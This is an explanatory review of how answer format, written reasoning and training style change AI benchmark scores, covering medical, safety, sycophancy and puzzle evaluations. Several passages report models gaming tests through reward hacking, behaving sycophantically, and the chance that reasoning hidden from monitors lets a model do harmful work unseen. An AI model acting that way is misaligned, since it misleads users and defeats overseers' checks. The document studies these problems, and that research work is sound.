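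Replies that omit the answer line can also distort a comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-reasoning version of Qwen3.6, an Alibaba model, scored 83.3% on mathematics, while the original scored 92.9%. The Greek-reasoning version left out the requested answer line on 18% of the problems. Among replies that included the line, the two versions scored 95.8% and 96.0%. Most of the apparent loss may therefore have come from missing answer lines, unless the Greek-reasoning version left them out mainly on hard problems.

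An earlier account by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed.

For models trained to follow instructions, reading the written answer still seems better than comparing probabilities. Gringras cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that written answers were more stable than the probability of the first token when they made small changes to a test. No extraction rule removes a model's preference for certain positions on the list, however. Other work that Gringras cites found that reordering the options alone could change accuracy by between 13% and 75%. (How evaluators read the choice also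 matters when they test whether a model has lost knowledge through unlearning, which a later section covers.)

### The same patient, two verdicts

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, directly compared the two formats on hard medical cases. They gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 cases from real patients, nearly all with an X-ray or other image. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed every grade. Overall, the systems passed only 47 of 224 evaluations.

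Six of the patients appeared twice, once with a list of options and once with an open question, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. The two verdicts differed in 16 pairs. The system passed only the open version in ten of these and only the multiple-choice version in six.

| Patient | Passed with options (of 7) | Passed with an open question (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease of the neck | 1 | 7 |
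| Pelvic injury | 1 | 1 |
| Failed repair of a knee | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with another illness | 2 | 0 |
| Several injuries to one leg | 4 | 2 |
| Child with a deformity on both sides | 0 | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that neither format is systematically easier, and the table supports this. The systems passed more often overall in the open format, 12 times to 8, but only because of the neck patient. For the other five patients, they passed seven times with options and five times without.

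The format may not have caused all 16 changes. Sharma and colleagues note that the systems' answers vary between runs, and without repeated trials in the same format, we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway. The best evidence for a real effect is the neck patient, for whom six systems changed their verdicts, all in the same direction.

The experts also used different standards for the two formats. To pass a multiple-choice case, a system had to pick the one correct option and support it with sound reasoning, so a lucky guess would usually fail. To pass an open case, it had to give an answer that would be acceptable care if someone acted on it, and more than one plan may meet that standard.

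The lists were also designed to be difficult, with several wrong options taken from answers that systems had given to the open questions. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Options usually help a model by narrowing the possibilities, but a well-chosen wrong option can mislead it.

### When a loss becomes a gain

A change of format can also make a model look as if training has damaged it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models to reason in Greek, and all 12 trained versions did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. This looked like forgetting, a common side effect of further training, but the loss became a gain of 1.7 points when the models were given 300 of the same questions and asked for only a letter.

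The commonsense knowledge was probably still there, since removing the long written answer restored the scores. The gain of about five questions out of 300 means little, because when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with different random seeds, its average score on a broader test varied by 7.7 points. The original loss is less likely to be noise because it appeared in all 12 versions.

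Letter-only answers would have been a bad choice for the whole test. On logic questions with three possible answers, they cut the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore treat the format as valid for commonsense but not for logic. An evaluator who used letters throughout would have correctly found that the training hadn't caused a commonsense loss, but wrongly concluded that the original model couldn't do logic.

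### Do models look safer when they answer freely?

Safety tests also often use multiple choice, although people usually talk to models in ordinary prose. Gringras came to this question by accident while studying scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to turn it into an agent. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a task into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. It lowered the average score on four safety tests from 75.9% to 68.6%.

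Gringras traced the messages between the parts and found that the answer options had almost always disappeared. They were present in half of the 150 tasks that reached the splitting step, but in no more than five messages at any later working position. The model answered fragments of a question without seeing the options, and then had to use those answers to choose one.

Gringras restored the missing answer options for 200 items and five models. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in safe answers for four models and none for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the scaffold, and 186 through the scaffold with the options restored. Restoring the options also changed the instructions in each message, so the options alone may not explain the whole recovery. Still, an evaluator testing an agent may change the question format without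 realizing it.

To study format separately, Gringras wrote multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 items and gave both to five models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered each version twice, once directly and once through several parallel calls that all saw the full question, for a total of 4,400 answers. The parallel calls hardly changed the average scores, so the results below combine both methods.

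The safety items came from three tests. BBQ measures social bias with short passages about people. In about half of the BBQ items here, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. The sycophancy items describe a user with strong opinions and test whether the model simply agrees. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. For comparison, Gringras added MMLU questions and a few factual questions about AI systems, neither of which measures safety.

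| Test | Items | Multiple choice (% safe or correct) | Open-ended (% safe or correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Models looked safer in the open-ended format on all three safety tests, but less knowledgeable on MMLU. The format also changed how the models ranked on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 ranked first with answer options, at 57.1%, and rose only to 60.0% without them. Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0% and took first place.

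These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. Gringras's earlier account gave 83.0% for BBQ in the multiple-choice format, which made the difference 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The revised paper doesn't explain the change. Every other number in the table stayed the same, including BBQ's open-ended score, so the most likely reason seems to be a correction to how the multiple-choice answers were marked. If so, the marking affected the original BBQ result more than the format did.

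Gringras preregistered the main scaffold study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. The earlier version of the paper described the format experiment as preregistered and confirmatory too, but the revised version calls it exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection. The format results are therefore better read as a promising first measurement than as a confirmed prediction.

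Even the smaller BBQ difference may not be mainly about bias. On the 28 items where the passage contains the answer, models got 91.1% right with options and 99.3% without, and these items account for about four fifths of the difference. A model can get such an item wrong because it is too cautious. In a related experiment, six models chose "unknown" on 9.4% of the items where the passage contained the answer, even under plain instructions. Some models that looked more biased in the multiple-choice format may just have been too cautious.

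### Is the open-ended grader too kind?

One objection is that Gringras used different graders for the two formats. A program marked the multiple-choice answers by matching letters, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. If Gemini graded leniently, models would look safer in the open-ended format even if they behaved the same in both.

In the earlier account, Gringras replied that a lenient judge should have raised every open-ended score. Instead, the MMLU score fell by 9.2 points and scores on the questions about AI hardly changed. This is a reasonable argument that the judge wasn't lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient only about safety, since it had separate instructions for each test. Deciding whether a reply matches a known fact is also much easier than deciding whether it gives in to a user's opinion.

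The questions about AI are a weak control because there were only ten of them. The uncertainty on the 1-point difference runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 15, so a moderately generous judge could easily go unnoticed.

Gringras also had 30 open BBQ answers audited. The audit found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but the auditor was an AI agent and wasn't blinded to which answers it was checking. GPT-5.2's marks matched the original ones on 90% of about 200 sampled answers, but that sample came from the main study and contained none of the open-ended answers in question. Sycophantic and independent replies were about equally long, so a judge's bias towards long or short answers wouldn't explain the result.

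Gringras now accepts that these checks can't exclude a lenient judge, and says that the differences reflect the whole procedure, including the marking. Human graders who don't know which model wrote each answer could resolve much of this uncertainty. Someone else should also repeat the experiment, as Gringras recommends, because Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software and was also one of the models tested. The sycophancy items came from an older model in the same family.

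A lenient judge probably doesn't fully explain the increase on sycophancy, which ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus 4.6. A judge that passed doubtful answers at the same rate for every model would produce more similar increases. But the judge could still favour a certain style, such as polite replies that cover both sides, and some models may write that way more than others.

### An older result with a different reading

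*Fake Alignment*, by Wang, Teng and colleagues, had already reported in 2023 that the models it tested tended to do well on open-ended safety questions and much worse on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Both studies found that models look safer when the questions are open-ended, but they disagree about what the difference means.

Wang, Teng and colleagues think the multiple-choice score exposes a real weakness. In their view, safety training taught the models how to reply to a dangerous question in prose without giving them a broader understanding of what is safe, so the models failed when the same issue appeared in an unfamiliar form. The researchers call this mismatched generalization, and the "fake" in the title refers to good behaviour that depends on a familiar kind of question.

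Gringras makes a weaker claim, that the two procedures give different scores and neither has been shown to be the true one. The studies may reach different conclusions partly because they tested different models. Wang, Teng and colleagues tested models from 2023, many of which were poor at multiple-choice questions of any kind. Gringras's models are much stronger and score 85.4% on MMLU with options, so they clearly understand the format. Their low sycophancy scores need another explanation, such as the option that agrees with the user, which they see only in the multiple-choice version.

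Which reading matters more depends on how people will use the model. The open-ended score is closer to actual use for a chatbot that only writes prose. But for an agent that repeatedly chooses from a menu of actions, not picking the safe option is a real failure, even if the same model would explain the safe choice well in conversation.

Other studies that Gringras cites fit the general pattern but don't establish its cause. Mou and colleagues found that most models did worse when they had to judge or choose between answers than when they wrote their own. SafetyBench, which introduced a multiple-choice safety test, reports that scores on the test correlate with how safe models' written answers are. The formats can still differ greatly despite this correlation, because every model can score lower on one of them while the ranking stays roughly the same.

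### What the options add and take away

On knowledge tests, the simplest advantage of a list is that the model can guess. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / n

The models Gringras tested scored 76.2% on open-ended MMLU, 9.2 points lower than with options. If they can answer only that 76.2% without guessing, guessing among four options on the rest would raise their score to 0.762 + 0.238/4, or about 82%. Guessing could therefore explain about 6 of the 9.2 points.

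Some of the loss also came from questions that make little sense without answer options. Gringras found three MMLU items whose wording referred to the options. Leaving them out cut the difference from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models answered directly. Blind guessing would produce a difference of about that size, so the result is only weak evidence that models recognize facts they can't recall.

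Models rarely have to guess blindly. Someone who knows nothing about tides can still rule out earthquakes as their cause, and each option ruled out improves the odds. A study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Gringras, found that models often choose the least wrong option without recognizing the right one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) found that the options in many well-known tests reveal a good deal about which one is correct, even without the question.

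Chandak and colleagues propose keeping the question but removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. This is a narrower task than judging an answer without a reference, and in their tests the second model's grades agreed closely with those of human graders. The method suits questions with one short correct answer. It is less useful for testing sycophancy or assessing a treatment plan, where many different answers could be acceptable.

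Someone who asks a model for dangerous knowledge usually has no list of options to give it, so the model must recall the answer. A high multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how much the model would help. A low score can understate what a model can do, as when six medical systems failed the neck patient's case with options and passed it without them. Developers often rely on multiple-choice tests to measure dangerous knowledge.

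An open question also lets a model qualify its answer. The models hedged in 320 of their 600 open BBQ answers, and 320 of the 600 were answers to items whose passage didn't settle the question. Gringras's records don't show whether these are the same 320 answers, but if they are, the models hedged exactly when they should have.

In a follow-up, Gringras gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ten BBQ items and told them to name a person. All 20 of their answers had passed as safe in the ordinary open-ended format. Under the new instruction, 8 of GPT-5.2's ten answers passed, but only 4 of DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek's perfect open-ended score therefore seems to have depended heavily on being free to say that the passage didn't give the answer. The exact numbers won't carry over to other items, because Gringras chose these ten based on how models had done on them in multiple-choice form, and the judge still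 accepted some refusals to name anyone.

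## How much of an ability depends on room to write out reasoning?

Written reasoning gives a model more computation, unlike other parts of an answer's style such as bold type, which adds a few tokens and changes only how the result is presented. Without written reasoning, a model can lose most of the steps it would have used to find the answer.

### Why each written token adds a step

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce each token, a transformer runs the text so far through the stack once, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it computed, at the current position or any earlier one, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

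Writing a token gets around this limit. The new token is fed back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass reached only at the last layer. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer has made 500 passes, and each can build on the ones before.

Suppose a ball starts under the second of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. A model with room to write can record the ball's position after every swap (5, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3). Each position depends only on the one before it and the next swap, so every step is easy. A model that must answer at once has to work out the effect of all six swaps before it writes anything.

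Instead of taking the swaps one at a time, the model could combine them in pairs, then combine the results, and so on, which takes three rounds for six swaps and ten for a thousand. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps while the number of layers stays fixed, so this method also fails on a long enough sequence. Adding up the coins in a thousand jars is much easier to do all at once, because the order doesn't matter.

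### The theory and its assumptions

Theorists make this argument precise by comparing a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, multiply and sort. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a single forward pass can't go beyond TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numbers are stored with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that if the precision is fixed too, the model stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't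 tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s.

A harder version of the cups puzzle involves tracking the full arrangement of five objects when every move amounts to an even number of swaps, so 60 arrangements are possible. Theorists generally believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Their belief rests on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow slowly deeper as the input gets longer.

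He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. They prove that

accuracy without the chain of thought ≤ ceiling of the task

for every transformer, however its developers trained it. "Without the chain of thought" covers deleting the reasoning and also replacing it with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. If the conjecture holds, the ceiling for the 60-arrangement puzzle on long sequences is barely above 1 in 60, the chance of guessing right.

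Writing out steps raises the limit, and more steps raise it further. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but are enough for many tracking problems, including the cups, if their number grows in proportion to the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of these results, one idealized kind of transformer with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

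These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on real models. Their measure counts the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

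11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. The model can't do anything like 11,000 steps of reasoning in a pass, because adding up a thousand numbers inside one layer already uses ten of these operations.

The bound also depends on the model's design. Some experimental models feed their internal states back into the network instead of writing out tokens. Such a model could work through a long series of steps without writing anything a person could read, so an evaluator can't assume that a short visible answer took little computation.

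### What models do without written reasoning

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the 60-arrangement puzzle, for which the theory predicts a score. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every move reached 100% accuracy at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer immediately could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight.

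The researchers then presented the puzzle as an object turning through a series of rotations and gave it to Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters). The prompt listed the effect of every rotation, so the models needed no knowledge of geometry. With written reasoning, the largest model named the correct final orientation in 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations.

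A limit on depth can't explain a failure on four rotations, though He and colleagues count this result as confirmation of the theory. A two-layer network trained on the task handled about eight, and the Qwen3 models have many more layers. The Qwen3 models also did just as badly on two variants of the puzzle that circuits of fixed depth can solve. They had probably never learned to follow rotations in a single pass, and fine-tuning might teach them to do this for short sequences.

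In a mathematics study, He and colleagues let four open-weight reasoning models finish their reasoning, then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. On 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Without their reasoning, the larger models solved more problems than the smaller ones, but their accuracy fell by about as much. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points.

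They also cut the largest model's reasoning short, with these results on the AIME:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answers (%) | Problems where the kept part already states the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The two figures stay close together, so when the model succeeded with partial reasoning, it was probably copying an answer it had already written and hardly ever completing the remaining work in the final pass. Shuffling the sentences of the full reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence with the answer was still there to copy. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning.

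These losses may overstate how much the models need written reasoning. Their developers trained them to reason at length, so they may do badly when they have to answer immediately partly because they lack practice (see the next section). But GPT-4o, which lacks that training, also lost most of its accuracy in Fan's answer-only test, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of these results show how well the strongest closed models can answer immediately, because He and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

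Filler tokens can help separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its length. They give the network more positions to compute at, but because their content is fixed in advance, they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. In theory, they should therefore help with work the model can do in parallel but not with long serial problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but warns that this may not hold for larger models. An evaluator who wants an answer-only score should therefore try filler and repeated questions before treating the score as the model's best.

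Some evidence also comes from a more recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning switched on. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the model's reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan on a puzzle about restacking blocks. The written reasoning went through the blocks in order, working out which ones had to move first. We would expect this if the model relies heavily on the written steps to solve the puzzle.

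### When the answer is too long to write

A model can also run out of room because the answer itself is very long. A dispute about this began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models break down on puzzles above a certain size. Its best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

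Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked for the complete list of moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got bigger, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

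Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test measured the ability to write out a long list of moves rather than the ability to reason. At roughly ten tokens a move, the list for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures.

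Length can explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not those at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, citing a reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long". If so, the low score would reflect a propensity to stop early rather than a lack of capability.

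Shojaee and colleagues responded to critics by noting that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023. A model that was only shortening a correct list would leave moves out, but it wouldn't make illegal ones. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the example of a small Qwen3 model that, on seven disks, made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

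But an early mistake doesn't prove that a model lacks the method, because small errors add up quickly. The last two columns of this table assume that a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move | Chance at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
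| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to collapse between five and eight disks, and on long puzzles it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that errors compound rapidly because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

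Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the mistakes. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it did slightly worse, failing at eight disks where it had scored 18% with sampling. Unlucky sampling is therefore a poor explanation, but a model can still make a mistake when its most probable token is wrong. Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, which is better evidence against a constant error rate. Larger puzzles may make each move harder as well as requiring more moves.

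In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers present this as further evidence of weak reasoning, but it also fits Lawsen's result. If the models already knew the method, as the programs they wrote suggest, telling them wouldn't help. They had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

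Writing out the list of moves tests whether a model can follow a procedure for a long time and keep track of the disks, while writing a program tests whether it can state the procedure, because a computer then does the tracking. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so a correct program may show memory more than understanding. This objection is fair if the question is how well a model reasons. But the program is the better test if an evaluator wants to know whether a model with access to a computer can get the disks moved.

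### What later replications found

Several later studies support the view that the output limit wasn't the main cause of the failures on medium-sized puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the single-reply test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and none of the replies got cut off.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position that the previous one had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure and not from the length of the output. But one bad reply still spoils the whole attempt, so compounding errors could explain part of the result. When two copies of the model took turns, they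 did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. At ten tokens a move, a million moves would fill about ten million tokens, far more than a single reply can hold, so the system had to divide the work. MAKER's success and the failure of Gemini's shorter replies suggest that splitting a task can help a great deal, but that the benefit depends heavily on how the system catches errors.

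In another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen also pointed out that this puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet models had scored zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but note that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

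All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks at which they failed does not show what newer models can do.

### Hidden abilities and missing means

To interpret a low score, it helps to ask whether any amount of prompting or training could raise it without changing the format. If a model does badly because it rarely saw XML in training, the score understates its ability, and some practice with XML may raise it. Fine-tuning by Do and colleagues, for example, nearly removed the differences between ways of marking an answer.

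A model that must follow a thousand rotations and answer at once can't write out the steps it would use to do the task. If the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, training won't make up for the missing steps once the sequence is long enough. A model also can't list every move for 15 disks under a limit of 64,000 tokens, because the list doesn't fit. The four-rotation problems are harder to classify. The Qwen3 models failed them in the answer-only format but have enough layers to solve them, so only trying to train the models in that format could show whether they could learn to.

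How much reasoning a safety evaluator should let a model write out depends on the threat. Someone using a model to plan a cyberattack can let it reason at length, run programs and split the work into parts. A score from a test that allows only a final answer, or that forces a function call with no space for reasoning, is weak evidence of how much help that person would get.

The same score is more useful for judging whether people could catch a model while it is doing a harmful task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure for this purpose. If the task needs more serial steps than a standard transformer can perform between two tokens, the model has to write out some of its reasoning, and a monitor may be able to read it. A low answer-only score on such a task is modest evidence that the model couldn't do it without writing out reasoning, provided the evaluator has also tried training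 the model to answer immediately.

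## Can a skill learned in one answer style be used in another?

Most of the losses described so far were measured in finished models, and outsiders rarely know which answer styles a model was trained on. A more direct test is to teach a model something new in one style and then ask for it in another. If accuracy drops in the second style, the skill is tied to the first, and an evaluator who tests only in the second will underrate the model.

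In 2026, Ryd ran a test of this kind and posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Do capabilities generalize across propensities?* Ryd describes the results as intermediate progress. Inoculation prompting, a training method that works only if skills carry over in this way, motivated the test.

### Asking for a bad habit in order to avoid it

Models often learn something useful and something harmful from the same training data. Programming examples might improve a model's coding but also show it how to cheat on the tests that check its code. With inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad habit to the training examples, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will connect the habit with the instruction and behave well without it.

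Two groups proposed the method independently. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, but still often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because training changes a model most where the model assigns the text a low probability. Suppose a model would start its answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it (these numbers are invented). The instruction then lowers the surprisal of a Spanish opening, −log₂ p, from 6.6 bits to less than 0.1, so training has almost nothing left to correct. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more probable, so the model still learns them.

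A developer who wants a model to program better also needs the programming skill to appear without the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". In four supervised fine-tuning experiments, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and nearly as much of the wanted skill.

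Inoculation prompting has also worked outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Reward hacking can lead a model to misbehave in unrelated situations, and inoculation prompting reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90% in production RL training. Ryd wanted to know when the skill would carry over along with the good behaviour.

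### Two tasks, two styles, then a swap

Ryd trained a model on two tasks at once, one in each of two opposite styles. For example, the model might learn to answer one task in bold and the other in plain text. Ryd then tested each task in both styles, using an instruction in the prompt to set the style. Because the model had practised both styles during training, unfamiliarity with a style is an unlikely reason for a failure.

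The three pairs of styles differed in how much they should matter to solving the task:

- **Bold or plain.** The model either wraps its answer in the asterisks that mark bold type or leaves them out.
- **Hedging or confident.** It expresses uncertainty before committing to an answer, or states the answer firmly. The extra words contain no work on the problem.
- **Reasoning or no reasoning.** It writes out steps before the answer, or gives only the answer.

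Claude Sonnet wrote the hedging, confident and reasoning examples. (Training on another model's writing can itself weaken older skills, which the next section discusses.)

Ryd chose tasks that the models could barely do before training, because an existing skill might carry over more easily than a new one. The first was a puzzle from an earlier post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. The prompt contains one table that matches Greek letters to whole numbers and another that matches numbers to colours. The model gets two letters and must name a colour. If α is 9 and δ is 4, it has to subtract 4 from 9 and give the colour listed for 5. The instructions don't mention subtraction, so the model has to work out the rule from its training examples. Both tables change every time, so memorizing them doesn't help.

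Another task used 1,429 questions about events in 2024. All of these events happened after the training data cutoff of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. About half the questions were about events after the cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight OpenAI model. The hardest task was a set of chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model reads a position in standard notation and must find the best continuation. Ryd trained both models, but the results below are for gpt-oss-120b.

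### The performance gap and adherence

Ryd's main measure is the performance gap, which is 0 when a model does equally well in both styles and 1 when it can't do the task at all in the swapped style. The simplest formula with these properties is

performance gap = (accuracy in the trained style − accuracy in the swapped style) / accuracy in the trained style

If a model gets 80% of the table puzzles right in bold and 76% in plain text, the gap is 4/80, or 0.05. If it solves 40% of the chess puzzles in a confident tone and 20% when it hedges, the gap is 20/40, or 0.5.

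The gap can understate a loss when a model can guess the answer, as it can on the multiple-choice questions about 2024. With four options, a model that had lost everything it learned would still get about 25% right by guessing. If it scored 80% in the trained style, its gap would be 55/80, or 0.69, instead of 1. Questions that gpt-oss-120b could answer before the experiment also make the gap understate the loss.

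A model may also ignore the request to change style. Ryd therefore measured adherence, the share of answers in the swapped condition that use the requested style. Low adherence can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model solves 40% of the chess puzzles in its trained style and 20% in the other, but follows the instruction to switch only 60% of the time. Its measured accuracy will be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40%, or 28%, so the measured gap will be 0.3 instead of 0.5. Ryd stopped reporting results once adherence fell below 50%.

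### What carried over

On the table puzzle and the questions about 2024, the skill carried over almost completely between bold and plain text and between hedging and confident answers, with a slight gap on the table puzzle, which needs a small calculation. The bold and plain results are less reliable than the others because adherence to the requested style fell quickly. If the model was still using bold when Ryd asked for plain text, its success is weak evidence that the skill had carried over.

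Whether the model reasoned before answering made more of a difference. When gpt-oss-120b had learned to answer the questions about 2024 with reasoning, it had trouble answering them directly, and the gap grew steadily during training. The limits on a single forward pass don't explain this, because recalling who won an election doesn't require a long series of steps. Ryd suggests that the model had come to rely on the extra tokens.

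One possible explanation is the order of the training text. The examples train the model to write reasoning after the question, and then to give an answer after both. They never train it to give the answer straight after the question. Claude Sonnet had the correct answer when it wrote the reasoning, so the new fact may often have appeared there first. The model could then have learned to recall the fact partway through an explanation without learning to recall it immediately.

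On chess, the gap was substantial even for the two cosmetic pairs of styles. For roughly the first 5,000 training steps, accuracy in the swapped style either rose more slowly than in the trained style or levelled off. After that, further training reduced accuracy in the swapped style.

This late decline is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on inoculation prompting, but there is little evidence for it. On chess, adherence dropped so quickly that Ryd had only about 1,000 steps of usable results for bold and plain text, and almost none for reasoning. The results after 5,000 steps could only have come from the hedging and confident styles.

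### Difficulty, length and a stubborn style

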